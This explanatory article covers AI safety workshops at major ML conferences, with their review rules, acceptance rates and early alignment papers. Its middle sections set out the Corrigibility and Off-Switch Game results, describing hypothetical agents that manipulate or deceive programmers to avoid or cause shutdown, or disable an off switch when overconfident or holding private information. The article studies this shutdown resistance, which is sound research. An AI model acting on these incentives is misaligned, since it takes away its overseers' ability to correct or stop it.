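# AI safety workshops at major AI conferences as a route from forum writing to reviewed papers

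## How conference workshops work and why forum researchers used them

An AI safety workshop is a one- or two-day meeting that runs alongside a large artificial intelligence conference. Its own organizers choose the papers. Since 2015, such workshops have included work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Much of the early writing on alignment appeared outside universities. Some was posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI that opened in 2009, and later on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. Authors there could have readers within hours, but few of those readers built machine learning systems for a living, and none were obliged to review what they read. A workshop could provide some professional readers and some formal review, though how much depends on how it is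 organized.

### The conferences and their main tracks

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, whereas most other scientists use journals. The relevant machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). ICLR is the youngest, with its fourteenth edition in April 2026. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ICLR 2026*, it covers all areas of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Two older conferences, IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) and AAAI (the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), cover all of AI, including logic and planning. The 41st AAAI conference will be held in Montréal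 in February 2027 (AAAI, 2026).

Each conference has a main track of reviewed papers, which it publishes in its official proceedings. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook limits these papers to nine pages, excluding references and appendices. Review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Authors can respond to their reviews before an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision. NeurIPS later publicly posts the reviews of accepted papers. In 2025, 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs handled 21,575 submissions, and NeurIPS accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

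Workshops set their own rules for paper length and review. *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025* (Neel, 2025) invited short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The FLUID Workshop at AAAI follows the main conference, with double-blind review and three reviewers for each paper (*Submission Guidelines*). Another workshop, at AAAI-26, announced single-blind review in its *call for papers*, which means reviewers know the authors' names.

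People in the field regard workshop papers as less prestigious than main-track papers. When MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, announced its 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, it counted the 94 main-track papers and 16 workshop papers separately. Researchers tend to make the same distinction when they read a job applicant's publication list.

### From proposal to poster day

A workshop starts as a five-page proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou) allows three pages for the topic and programme and two for the organizers, and tells reviewers they need not read further. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues) described the same format. Proposers list their invited speakers and mark which ones have agreed, estimate attendance, and explain what they have done to make the team and the speaker list diverse.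 Under the 2025 rules, a team whose workshop has met before must also report how many papers it received and accepted.

In both years the chairs wanted a paragraph on each organizer's research interests, expertise and experience of running workshops. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues encourage junior researchers to take part and prefer only "some collective experience in organizing a complex event", which three doctoral students and one colleague who had run a workshop before could presumably show. The rules therefore don't guarantee that a NeurIPS workshop has senior organizers, and one has to look up the names to find out. IJCAI puts more weight on standing in the community, and in *Important Dates* it urges proposers to give evidence of earlier IJCAI workshops, tutorials or related publications. ICLR has an explicit seniority requirement for people who help assess proposals. For 2027, each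 team must nominate at least one mid-career or senior researcher from outside the team for that role.

The proposal also lists the programme committee, the people who will review the workshop's papers, and notes who has already agreed. In 2022 the chairs wanted nobody to review more than three papers. The 2025 guidance combines that limit with a target of three reviews per paper, so a workshop needs about as many reviewers as it has submissions. *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, reports that organizers expected 3,685 submissions, or about 92 for each of the 40 workshops. Organizers who need ninety reviewers will probably look first among people they know, and in a small field many of those people will also be authors.

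The conference appoints workshop chairs, who recruit reviewers for the proposals and then decide among themselves which to accept, using more than the review scores. Sedghi and colleagues conceded that reviews of proposals are perhaps more subjective than reviews of papers, and they also weighed the balance between research areas and between theory and application. Under the 2025 guidance on conflicts of interest, chairs may not organize a workshop or give an invited talk at one. Reviewers may not judge a proposal from anyone in their own organization, which for a large company means anyone in it worldwide, and they may not later accept an invitation to speak at a workshop they reviewed.

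Organizers learned on July 4, 2025 that their workshops had been accepted, then wrote and advertised their own calls for papers. The suggested submission deadline was August 22, and the date for decisions was fixed at September 22. So authors had about seven weeks to submit, and reviewers had a month to read the papers. Organizers often recruit more reviewers at this stage. Neel, for example, asked for volunteer reviewers in the same announcement as the interpretability workshop's call for papers.

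The 2025 guidance barred workshop organizers from assessing submissions from their own organization. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues went further by barring organizers from submitting papers to their own workshop, along with anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with them, such as their doctoral students and postdocs. The main-track handbook counts co-authoring a research article in the last three years as a personal conflict. If the workshop chairs use the same definition, a team of organizers with many recent co-authors could make a fair part of a small field ineligible to submit to their workshop.

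A workshop runs for seven to nine hours on a single day. Authors present posters, a few give short talks, and invited speakers and panels take up much of the remaining time. Organizers may introduce the day or moderate a panel but may not give talks. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* promises each workshop a room, microphones, poster boards and five free registrations. NeurIPS doesn't pay for travel, so some workshops have raised money elsewhere. AAAI's workshops are smaller, with roughly 25 to 65 participants planned for each in 2025.

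### How the proposal became the harder gate

Until recently, a competent team had a good chance of having its workshop proposal accepted. In most years, the chairs publish how many proposals they received and accepted. The NeurIPS counts come from the 2022 announcement by Sedghi and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues), and the list NeurIPS published for 2026. The ICLR counts come from *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues), Sui and colleagues for both 2024 and 2025, and ICLR (2026). The 2026 rows exclude invalid proposals; including them, NeurIPS received 477 proposals and ICLR received 151.

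| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% | Sedghi and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% | Lin and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% | Salim and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% | NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% | Walcott-Bryant and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% | Sui and colleagues |
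| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% | Sui and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% | ICLR |

The number of available rooms explains much of the change in workshop acceptance rates. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of NeurIPS proposals nearly doubled while the number of workshops fell from 63 to 56. For 2026, NeurIPS made room for 102 workshops across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, but the acceptance rate still fell. ICLR's rate rose in 2025 because the conference doubled its workshop capacity. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues write that the number of rooms at the venue sets the limit. By contrast, the NeurIPS 2025 programme chairs wrote that space played a negligible role in their decisions on main-track papers.

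Still, a proposal to hold a NeurIPS workshop in 2026 was slightly less likely to be accepted than a main-track paper was in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the applicant pools differ. It is also hard to compare a proposal's odds with those of a paper submitted to a workshop, because many workshops do not publish acceptance rates, though the organizers of SafeAI at AAAI did.

The conferences have also begun to limit workshop organizers and speakers. In 2026 NeurIPS capped each workshop at eight organizers and each person at organizing roles on two proposals; it found five violations. ICLR has the same two limits and also allows each invited speaker on at most two proposals. For 2027 it counts advisers and student volunteers toward the eight, so a proposal can't add a famous person in an honorary role without using one of those places.

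Competition has changed what a safety proposal can look like. For 2026, ICML advises proposers to choose a topic with broad appeal but a distinct focus, and gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too general to stand out. ICML also favours the first or second edition of a theme over a long-running series. NeurIPS says it is neutral about series, while IJCAI considers past attendance for workshops that have met before, so an annual safety workshop probably has a better chance at IJCAI than at ICML. In 2022 the NeurIPS chairs accepted a proposal titled "Workshop on Machine Learning Safety". None of the 102 workshops on the 2026 list has such a general title; the closest cover narrower topics such as agents, language model security and interpretability.

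### Archival and non-archival papers

Unlike archival papers, non-archival papers do not appear in permanent proceedings, even if anyone can download them, and their authors can still submit them elsewhere. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival under the 2026 guidance. Each workshop's organizers decide whether to post them on OpenReview, the website that conferences use to manage submissions and reviews.

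Workshops at AAAI and IJCAI differ in how they publish papers. FLUID's organizers publish no formal proceedings and ask authors to put their papers on a preprint server. The organizers of the CLEAR-AI Workshop, at the joint IJCAI-ECAI conference in 2026, planned to send its papers to CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings. Under the submission guidelines of a third workshop, at AAAI-26, authors with original work could choose whether to include it in a volume published by Springer.

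Whether a workshop is archival can affect whether an author may later submit the same paper to a main conference track. For its 2026 conference, AAAI refused to consider any paper that an archival journal or conference was reviewing or had already accepted. EAAI, the symposium on AI education that meets with AAAI, exempts "workshops without archival proceedings" from its own version of the rule. The NeurIPS handbook treats an archival submission by overlapping authors as prior work, and NeurIPS may reject both papers if publishing one would leave too little new in the other. The handbook explicitly allows authors to submit the same work to a non-archival workshop. Reviewers who recognize a paper from such a workshop are not allowed to mention it, because that could reveal who wrote it.

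An author with one good result therefore has to guess how much further it can be developed. Permanent proceedings give the paper a fixed reference that librarians and indexing services can handle, which may be the best outcome for a conceptual essay that no main track is likely to take. If an experiment needs another six months of work, a non-archival poster lets the author present it now and still publish the finished paper elsewhere. Papers are meant to move from workshops to main conferences, and NeurIPS does not want papers from its main conference to reappear in its workshops.

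NeurIPS lets authors submit a paper to the main track and a non-archival workshop at the same time. A paper that appears first at a workshop and later in the proceedings may therefore have been submitted to the main track by then, and the workshop may not have contributed to its later success.

### What forum writing lacked

A forum-style paper takes up a problem or idea first set out on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a similar site, or in the research groups around them. An experimental paper can qualify if it tests, for example, the old forum worry that a system might behave well only while it believes someone is watching. Work on making image classifiers robust to altered pictures usually doesn't qualify, even if it is presented at the same safety workshop.

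Forum posts received criticism, some of it better than a tired conference reviewer would write. But commenters chose what to read, nobody had to respond to objections, and there was no final decision to accept or reject the post. Academics could cite a post as a web page, but supervisors and hiring committees gave such citations little weight. The larger problem was that researchers who trained neural networks for a living looked for new work at conferences and in preprints, and could completely miss a long argument written in a forum's private vocabulary.

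Forum researchers could submit to the main track, but their reviewers would have had no background in the subject. The NeurIPS programme chairs wrote in 2025 that even experienced reviewers may struggle with a topic "when the relevant expert communities are still emerging". They also had much newer subjects in mind, but the description fits alignment in 2015 well. Workshop organizers can avoid this problem because they write the call for papers and choose the committee. They can declare an unfamiliar problem in scope and send the paper to people who already know the argument. Short formats also help. Araujo and colleagues encourage ICLR workshops to accept "tiny" papers, partly to reach authors who are not regulars at machine learning conferences.

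The same freedom limits the value of an acceptance as evidence. It shows that the organizers, usually on the advice of two or three reviewers they chose, found the paper relevant and worth discussing, but not that the results are right. Workshops exist for work in progress, and organizers may accept a paper because it is promising. Neel's call for papers, for example, was open to any submission that argued convincingly for why it furthered the field. The conference itself has not endorsed the paper either, because its workshop chairs approved only a five-page proposal for the workshop, generally before authors had submitted anything.

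Main-track acceptance is better evidence than workshop acceptance, since authors respond to the reviews and area chairs then make their own judgement, but the difference is easy to overstate. The NeurIPS chairs described their 2025 process as noisy, with many first-time area chairs and some reviewers who raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors. Three specialists reading carefully for a small workshop could well catch an error that such a process misses, though this depends on who the specialists are.

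## The first alignment papers at AAAI and NIPS workshops, 2015 to 2017

Alignment researchers first gained a regular place at a major AI conference through the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, which AAAI hosted in Austin, Texas, on January 25, 2015. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, edited the proceedings, which contain 14 papers according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*AAAI Workshop*, 2015). Judging by titles and authors, four or five came from forum research or closely related work. One was *Corrigibility*, on how to build an agent that does not resist being switched off.

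Most of the other speakers had different concerns. A speaker from Liverpool's Centre for Autonomous Systems Technology recalled in *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* that nearly all the talks about ethical dilemmas used the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway train from five people towards one. The speaker, who worked on proving that robots follow ethical rules, also described an alignment problem from the workshop, citing *Corrigibility*. An AI that maximizes a single score might learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would force it to make a lower-scoring choice. The workshop therefore exposed at least one academic from another field to the idea.

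The workshop returned in Phoenix in February 2016 as AI, Ethics, and Society. dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016) lists 11 papers and seven editors, all established professors, including Walsh, Moshe Vardi and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. At least three of the papers came from forum research, including Jessica Taylor's on quantilizers, a design for agents that optimize less hard. People with grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, gave the afternoon talks. The tentative schedule in the institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists 13 of them. Benja Fallenstein spoke on aligning superintelligence and Paul Christiano on human oversight, in the same hour as Manuela Veloso and Percy Liang, two well-known academics. The institute had therefore indirectly chosen many of that day's speakers through its grants.

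Six people organized the third edition, held in San Francisco on February 4, 2017. AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* lists Walsh as chair, along with four other established academics and Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student. Walsh and another organizer, Judy Goldsmith, gave talks at their own workshop, a practice NeurIPS now forbids. AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists ten papers, of which *The Off-Switch Game* most clearly grew out of forum research. AAAI's workshops were about as small then as in 2025 (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016, *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*). The organizers do not appear to have published acceptance rates or review rules, so it is hard to know how selective they were.

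In 2018 AAAI and the ACM, the main professional society for computing, turned the theme into a full conference with the same name. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* lists Francesca Rossi, a speaker at the 2016 workshop, among the conference's programme chairs.

### Reliable machine learning

A younger group took a different approach. In April 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, sent a mailing list the call for papers for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop at ICML that June. Steinhardt (2016) lists organizers including Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the call, the organizers asked how people can know that a system that worked in the past will keep working on unfamiliar inputs, a question machine learning researchers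 could answer without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The second edition met at NIPS in Barcelona on December 9, 2016. Steinhardt organized it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, Adrian Weller, a research fellow at Cambridge, and two assistant professors, David Duvenaud and Liang. Steinhardt's September call for papers, *CfP* (2016), added "value learning" to the topics, meaning how a system can learn what people want and how it should act while unsure. NeurIPS's official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, omits that topic and presents the workshop as reliability engineering. The invited talks mixed the two subjects. Anca Dragan, an assistant professor at Berkeley, gave *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016), and Martin Zinkevich of Google gave *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016).

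Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the sponsors, counts 29 papers "in AI safety" at the workshop and describes such meetings as a way to embed safety in the wider field and provide a place to publish. The centre must be using "safety" broadly, given how much of the call concerned robustness and monitoring. A participant writing for the Future of Life Institute made a more modest claim, that other events at NIPS dealt with near-term safety while this workshop "also covered long-term problems".

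Neither of Steinhardt's calls described the review process, but Weller's call for the next edition, at ICML in August 2017, did. *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (2017) asked for papers of up to four pages and said that review was not blind. It set two deadlines, with decisions about two weeks after each, so that people who needed to arrange travel could get an early answer. In two weeks, reviewers can judge whether the idea in a four-page paper is interesting, but they will struggle to check a long proof.

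By December 2017 the NIPS workshop had the word "aligned" in its title. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, Dragan and David Krueger, a doctoral student in Montréal, organized *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Three of the five were students, and the other two had been assistant professors for only a few years. They asked for work on learning complex human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and information of both AI systems and their users. Jan Leike of DeepMind spoke on *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) and Owain Evans of Oxford on *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017). Ian Goodfellow, known for his work on inputs that fool neural networks, gave *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. Senior people ran the early workshops at AAAI, but students largely organized those at NIPS, where established researchers lent their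 names and gave talks.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* grew out of work done outside the conferences. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, later at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. He pointed out that a very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, and proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion instead. He then worked on *Corrigibility*, which addressed the wider problem, with Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, all of MIRI. MIRI announced in *New paper* (2014) that the AAAI workshop had accepted it.

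An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that most agents will not be corrigible by default. An agent that maximizes a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, will usually get a higher score if it keeps running with its present goals. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, and to resist changes to its goals even when it knows its programmers made a mistake.

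To study this in a small model, they gave the agent a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function N for normal operation, which may contain errors, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine N and S into one function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
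2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes N.

The obvious combination is to use N when nobody presses the button and S when somebody does, but this can give the agent a reason to manipulate the programmers. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can shift that probability by 0.4 in either direction, but doing so reduces the value of normal operation by 1. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the programmers alone gives an expected 5, while deceiving them into pressing less often gives 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving them alone gives 15, while alarming them into pressing more often gives 18.9.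 The agent interferes in both cases. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that some manipulation to avoid shutdown becomes worthwhile if the reward for shutdown is low enough, and some manipulation to cause it becomes worthwhile if the reward is high enough. An agent with a high reward for shutdown might deliberately do harm so that somebody switches it off.

Setting the shutdown reward to exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example. But the value of normal operation changes as the agent acts and learns, so a fixed reward will soon be wrong. Soares and colleagues therefore turned to a variation on Armstrong's method, which adds a correction to S for each first action *a*:

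f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E is the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it expects to lose if someone presses the button, and the second cancels what it expects to receive from S. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds. It also shuts down when told to, because the correction depends only on its first action and can't affect how it chooses its second.

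Because of this balance, the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown command takes some effort, and that effort is wasted if the button is never pressed. The agent will not accept even a tiny loss in N to preserve its programmers' control over the machines, however low the result scores on S, which breaks the fourth condition.

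A coin toss illustrates the second failure. The toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching it has an expected value of 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, and since the agent evaluates its plan assuming nobody presses the button, it values the arm at 10. It builds the arm, which breaks the third condition. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this failure, but considered the machinery problem harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They did not find a solution and suggested that one might require abandoning utility maximization.

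### The off switch as a game

In *Corrigibility*, the agent has a fixed utility function, and pressing the button interferes with it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all at Berkeley, instead describes a robot that tries to maximize the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about its own goal.

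The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth some amount U that only the human knows.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
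|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Compared with acting at once, waiting gains the robot 4 on average, because it has a 0.4 chance of avoiding a loss of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The same reasoning applies to free information in decision theory, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

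All this holds only if the human's choice is linked to U. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 1 in the example, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human who presses the off switch at random to lightning, and note that this version of their model gives something like the indifference in *Corrigibility*.

Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected uncertainty about utility two years earlier. They imagined an agent that aims to maximize people's internal satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. Such an agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It can learn only within the range of possibilities its programmers gave it, so it can't discover that the range itself was a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* avoids this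 difficulty by assuming that the robot's beliefs about U are sound.

### When the human makes mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the human always chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues question this assumption themselves, giving the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

The worked example shows how much human error the robot will tolerate. If the human makes the right choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting is worth 10q − 4. That exceeds the 2 from acting only if q is above 0.6. For a human who is right nine times out of ten, waiting is worth 5, so the robot waits. If the robot is instead 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting for the same human is worth 8.5, so it acts without asking. In this simple case,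 the robot waits only if the human is right more often than the robot expects its own first guess to be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′(U) measures how quickly the human's approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if interventions came at random. The first is larger when the robot is less certain and the human more discerning. One could therefore make a robot more deferential by making it less certain, but only at a price. In their simulations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified produced less value for its user,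 and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

A confident robot is right to ignore the toddler, but one that is confident because of a programming error will also ignore a competent adult. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which mistakes in the programmers' model of the reward remove the incentive to obey shutdown commands. In an extreme version of the example, a robot that wrongly assigns probability 1 to +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, and loses by waiting for anyone who sometimes errs. Carey prefers systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. The objection is serious because people most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake.

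*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant, and proves that the AI can then have an incentive to disable the switch even if the human reasons perfectly. An AI with private information may expect the human to stop an action that the human would approve if they knew all the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the original model, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, investigate by itself and then decide.

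### Why one paper reached a main track

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) appeared as a preprint in November 2016, was presented at the AAAI workshop in February 2017, and was then published in the main track of IJCAI 2017, on pages 220 to 227. AAAI had already put the workshop papers in its digital library as a technical report, according to *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Anderson, Barták and colleagues, 2017), but this evidently did not stop IJCAI from publishing the paper. It counts as a conversion from workshop to main conference, but the workshop probably contributed little, because the argument was public more than two months before the meeting and IJCAI took place only six months after it.

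The workshop paper *Corrigibility* seems never to have had a main-track version, but it has had more influence than plenty of main-track papers. Other researchers still cite it and build on it a decade later. Thornley (2024) credits it with the shutdown problem and presents the problem as one that philosophers and decision theorists should work on. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that want to be shut down against *Corrigibility*'s warning that such agents would manipulate people to get their way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalizes *Corrigibility*'s results on shutdown resistance to a broad class of decision problems.

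The topic can't explain the difference, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem and cite *Corrigibility* for it. Armstrong himself had a paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind at another reviewed conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in 2016, on letting people interrupt a learning agent without distorting what it learns. By 2016, at least, reviewers would evidently accept work on off switches. The two-year gap may have mattered, since machine learning researchers were hearing much more about safety in 2016 than in 2014.

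*Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* both use expected utility and prove theorems. The theorems in *Corrigibility* mostly show why proposals fail, and the paper's eight references include philosophy, decision theory and Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, but nothing from a machine learning conference. *The Off-Switch Game* has a positive theorem and builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model of a robot learning a person's goals that the same four people had just published at NIPS. It also draws on the economics of employment contracts, so an IJCAI reviewer could relate it to existing research without having read any forum posts.

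The papers differed just as much in their authors' academic standing. *Corrigibility* had four authors, none of them a professor, while Hadfield-Menell was a student with three professors as co-authors. Two papers are too few to separate the effect of standing from that of the formalism, particularly as experienced academics are good at choosing a formalism that reviewers will recognize. Armstrong's case suggests that a researcher from the same circle could pass review with a constructive result about learning algorithms, though he too had a co-author from a leading laboratory. Soares and colleagues may also never have submitted *Corrigibility* to a main track, in which case no reviewer turned it down.

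## SafeAI at AAAI, 2019 to 2023

In January 2019, a year after AAAI's ethics workshop became a conference, a different group started the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, or SafeAI, in Honolulu. It met alongside AAAI again in New York in 2020, online in 2021 and 2022, and in Washington in February 2023. Alignment papers appeared every year, but most authors wrote about more immediate problems, such as self-driving cars, altered inputs and certification.

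### Engineers and existential-risk researchers

The *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) had editors from five institutions. Huáscar Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, a French public research laboratory, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen at Lockheed Martin, the American defence and aerospace company. José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool were university AI researchers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Three more people had joined by the time of *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020): John McDermid, a York professor who had long worked on safety-critical software; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute; and Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong.

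Safety engineers usually start from the hazards a machine could create. They expect its makers to write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the machine is safe enough for a particular use. This approach appears throughout the SafeAI programmes. In 2020, for example, a York group presented reusable patterns for such arguments about machine learning (dblp, *SafeAI@AAAI 2020*). The engineers also had contacts in industry, and the invited speakers over the years included people from Thales, Renault and Siemens.

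The university researchers were closer to AAAI's usual audience. Huang worked on verifying neural networks, and Hernández-Orallo on measuring how capable and general AI systems are. In a 2020 paper, Hernández-Orallo and John Burden treated safety as a matter of degree that depends on how general and capable a system is and how much control people have over it. In both 2021 and 2023, one of the eight questions the organizers put to authors was how capability and generality affect safety.

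The existential-risk researchers presumably account for much of the attention to more general systems. SafeAI's 2019 call for papers listed corrigibility, negative side effects, the safety of artificial general intelligence, and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Someone who had come across these problems on the Alignment Forum could therefore submit a paper on them using the same terms. CSER, the Cambridge centre, gave the same two reasons for supporting SafeAI as it had for supporting the 2016 NIPS workshop.

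SafeAI's organizers seem more senior than the students who ran the NIPS workshops, though the proceedings list their employers, not their ranks. Gabriel Pedroza of CEA headed the nine editors of the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022). For 2023, SafeAI's *Committees* lists four organizers and a separate steering committee of four. Ó hÉigeartaigh is on neither list, so Mallah, who was on the steering committee, was the only remaining member from an existential-risk institute.

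### What the organizers accepted

The organizers published their figures every year. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for 2019, and *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020) gives those for 2020. The organizers included the 2021 and 2023 figures in their prefaces, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) and *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Aha, Alderucci and colleagues reported the 2022 figures in AAAI's report on that year's workshops.

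| Year | Submissions | Full papers | Talks | Posters | Full-paper rate | Overall rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 | 12 | – | 10 | 36% | 67% | Barash and colleagues |
| 2020 | 45 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 29% | 67% | Bang and colleagues |
| 2021 | 44 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 29.5% | 56.8% | Espinoza and colleagues |
| 2022 | 53 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 34.0% | 62.3% | Aha and colleagues |
| 2023 | 48 | 17 | 0 | 11 | 35% | 58% | Pedroza and colleagues |

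The table's 2019 percentages are calculated from the paper counts, because the 39% rate that Barash and colleagues give would fit 13 papers better than 12. Over the five years, SafeAI accepted 73 of 223 submissions (33%) as full papers and 138 (62%) in some form. It was therefore moderately selective about full papers, while posters were much easier to get accepted. "A SafeAI paper" may mean either, since the organizers put most of the 2021 posters in the proceedings as short papers.

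### Review and publication

At least two members of the programme committee read each submission. Review was single-blind, though authors could choose to remove their names. For the 2020 meeting, SafeAI took full papers of six to eight pages, position papers of two to four pages, and one-page proposals for talks without a paper. The short position paper suited forum writers, who often had an argument but no experiment to report.

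The organizers also welcomed papers that AAAI had rejected and invited authors to include the reviews. AISafety, the sister workshop at IJCAI, made the same offer for papers IJCAI had rejected. This could help an alignment researcher whose AAAI reviewers hadn't understood why the problem mattered, because the SafeAI reviewers could see that from the comments and judge the paper afresh. The comments would also show them where to look if AAAI's reviewers had found a mistake in a proof. Some papers therefore moved from the main track to the workshop, the reverse of the route people usually have in mind, and a SafeAI paper that later appeared at a main conference might have been on its second or third attempt there.

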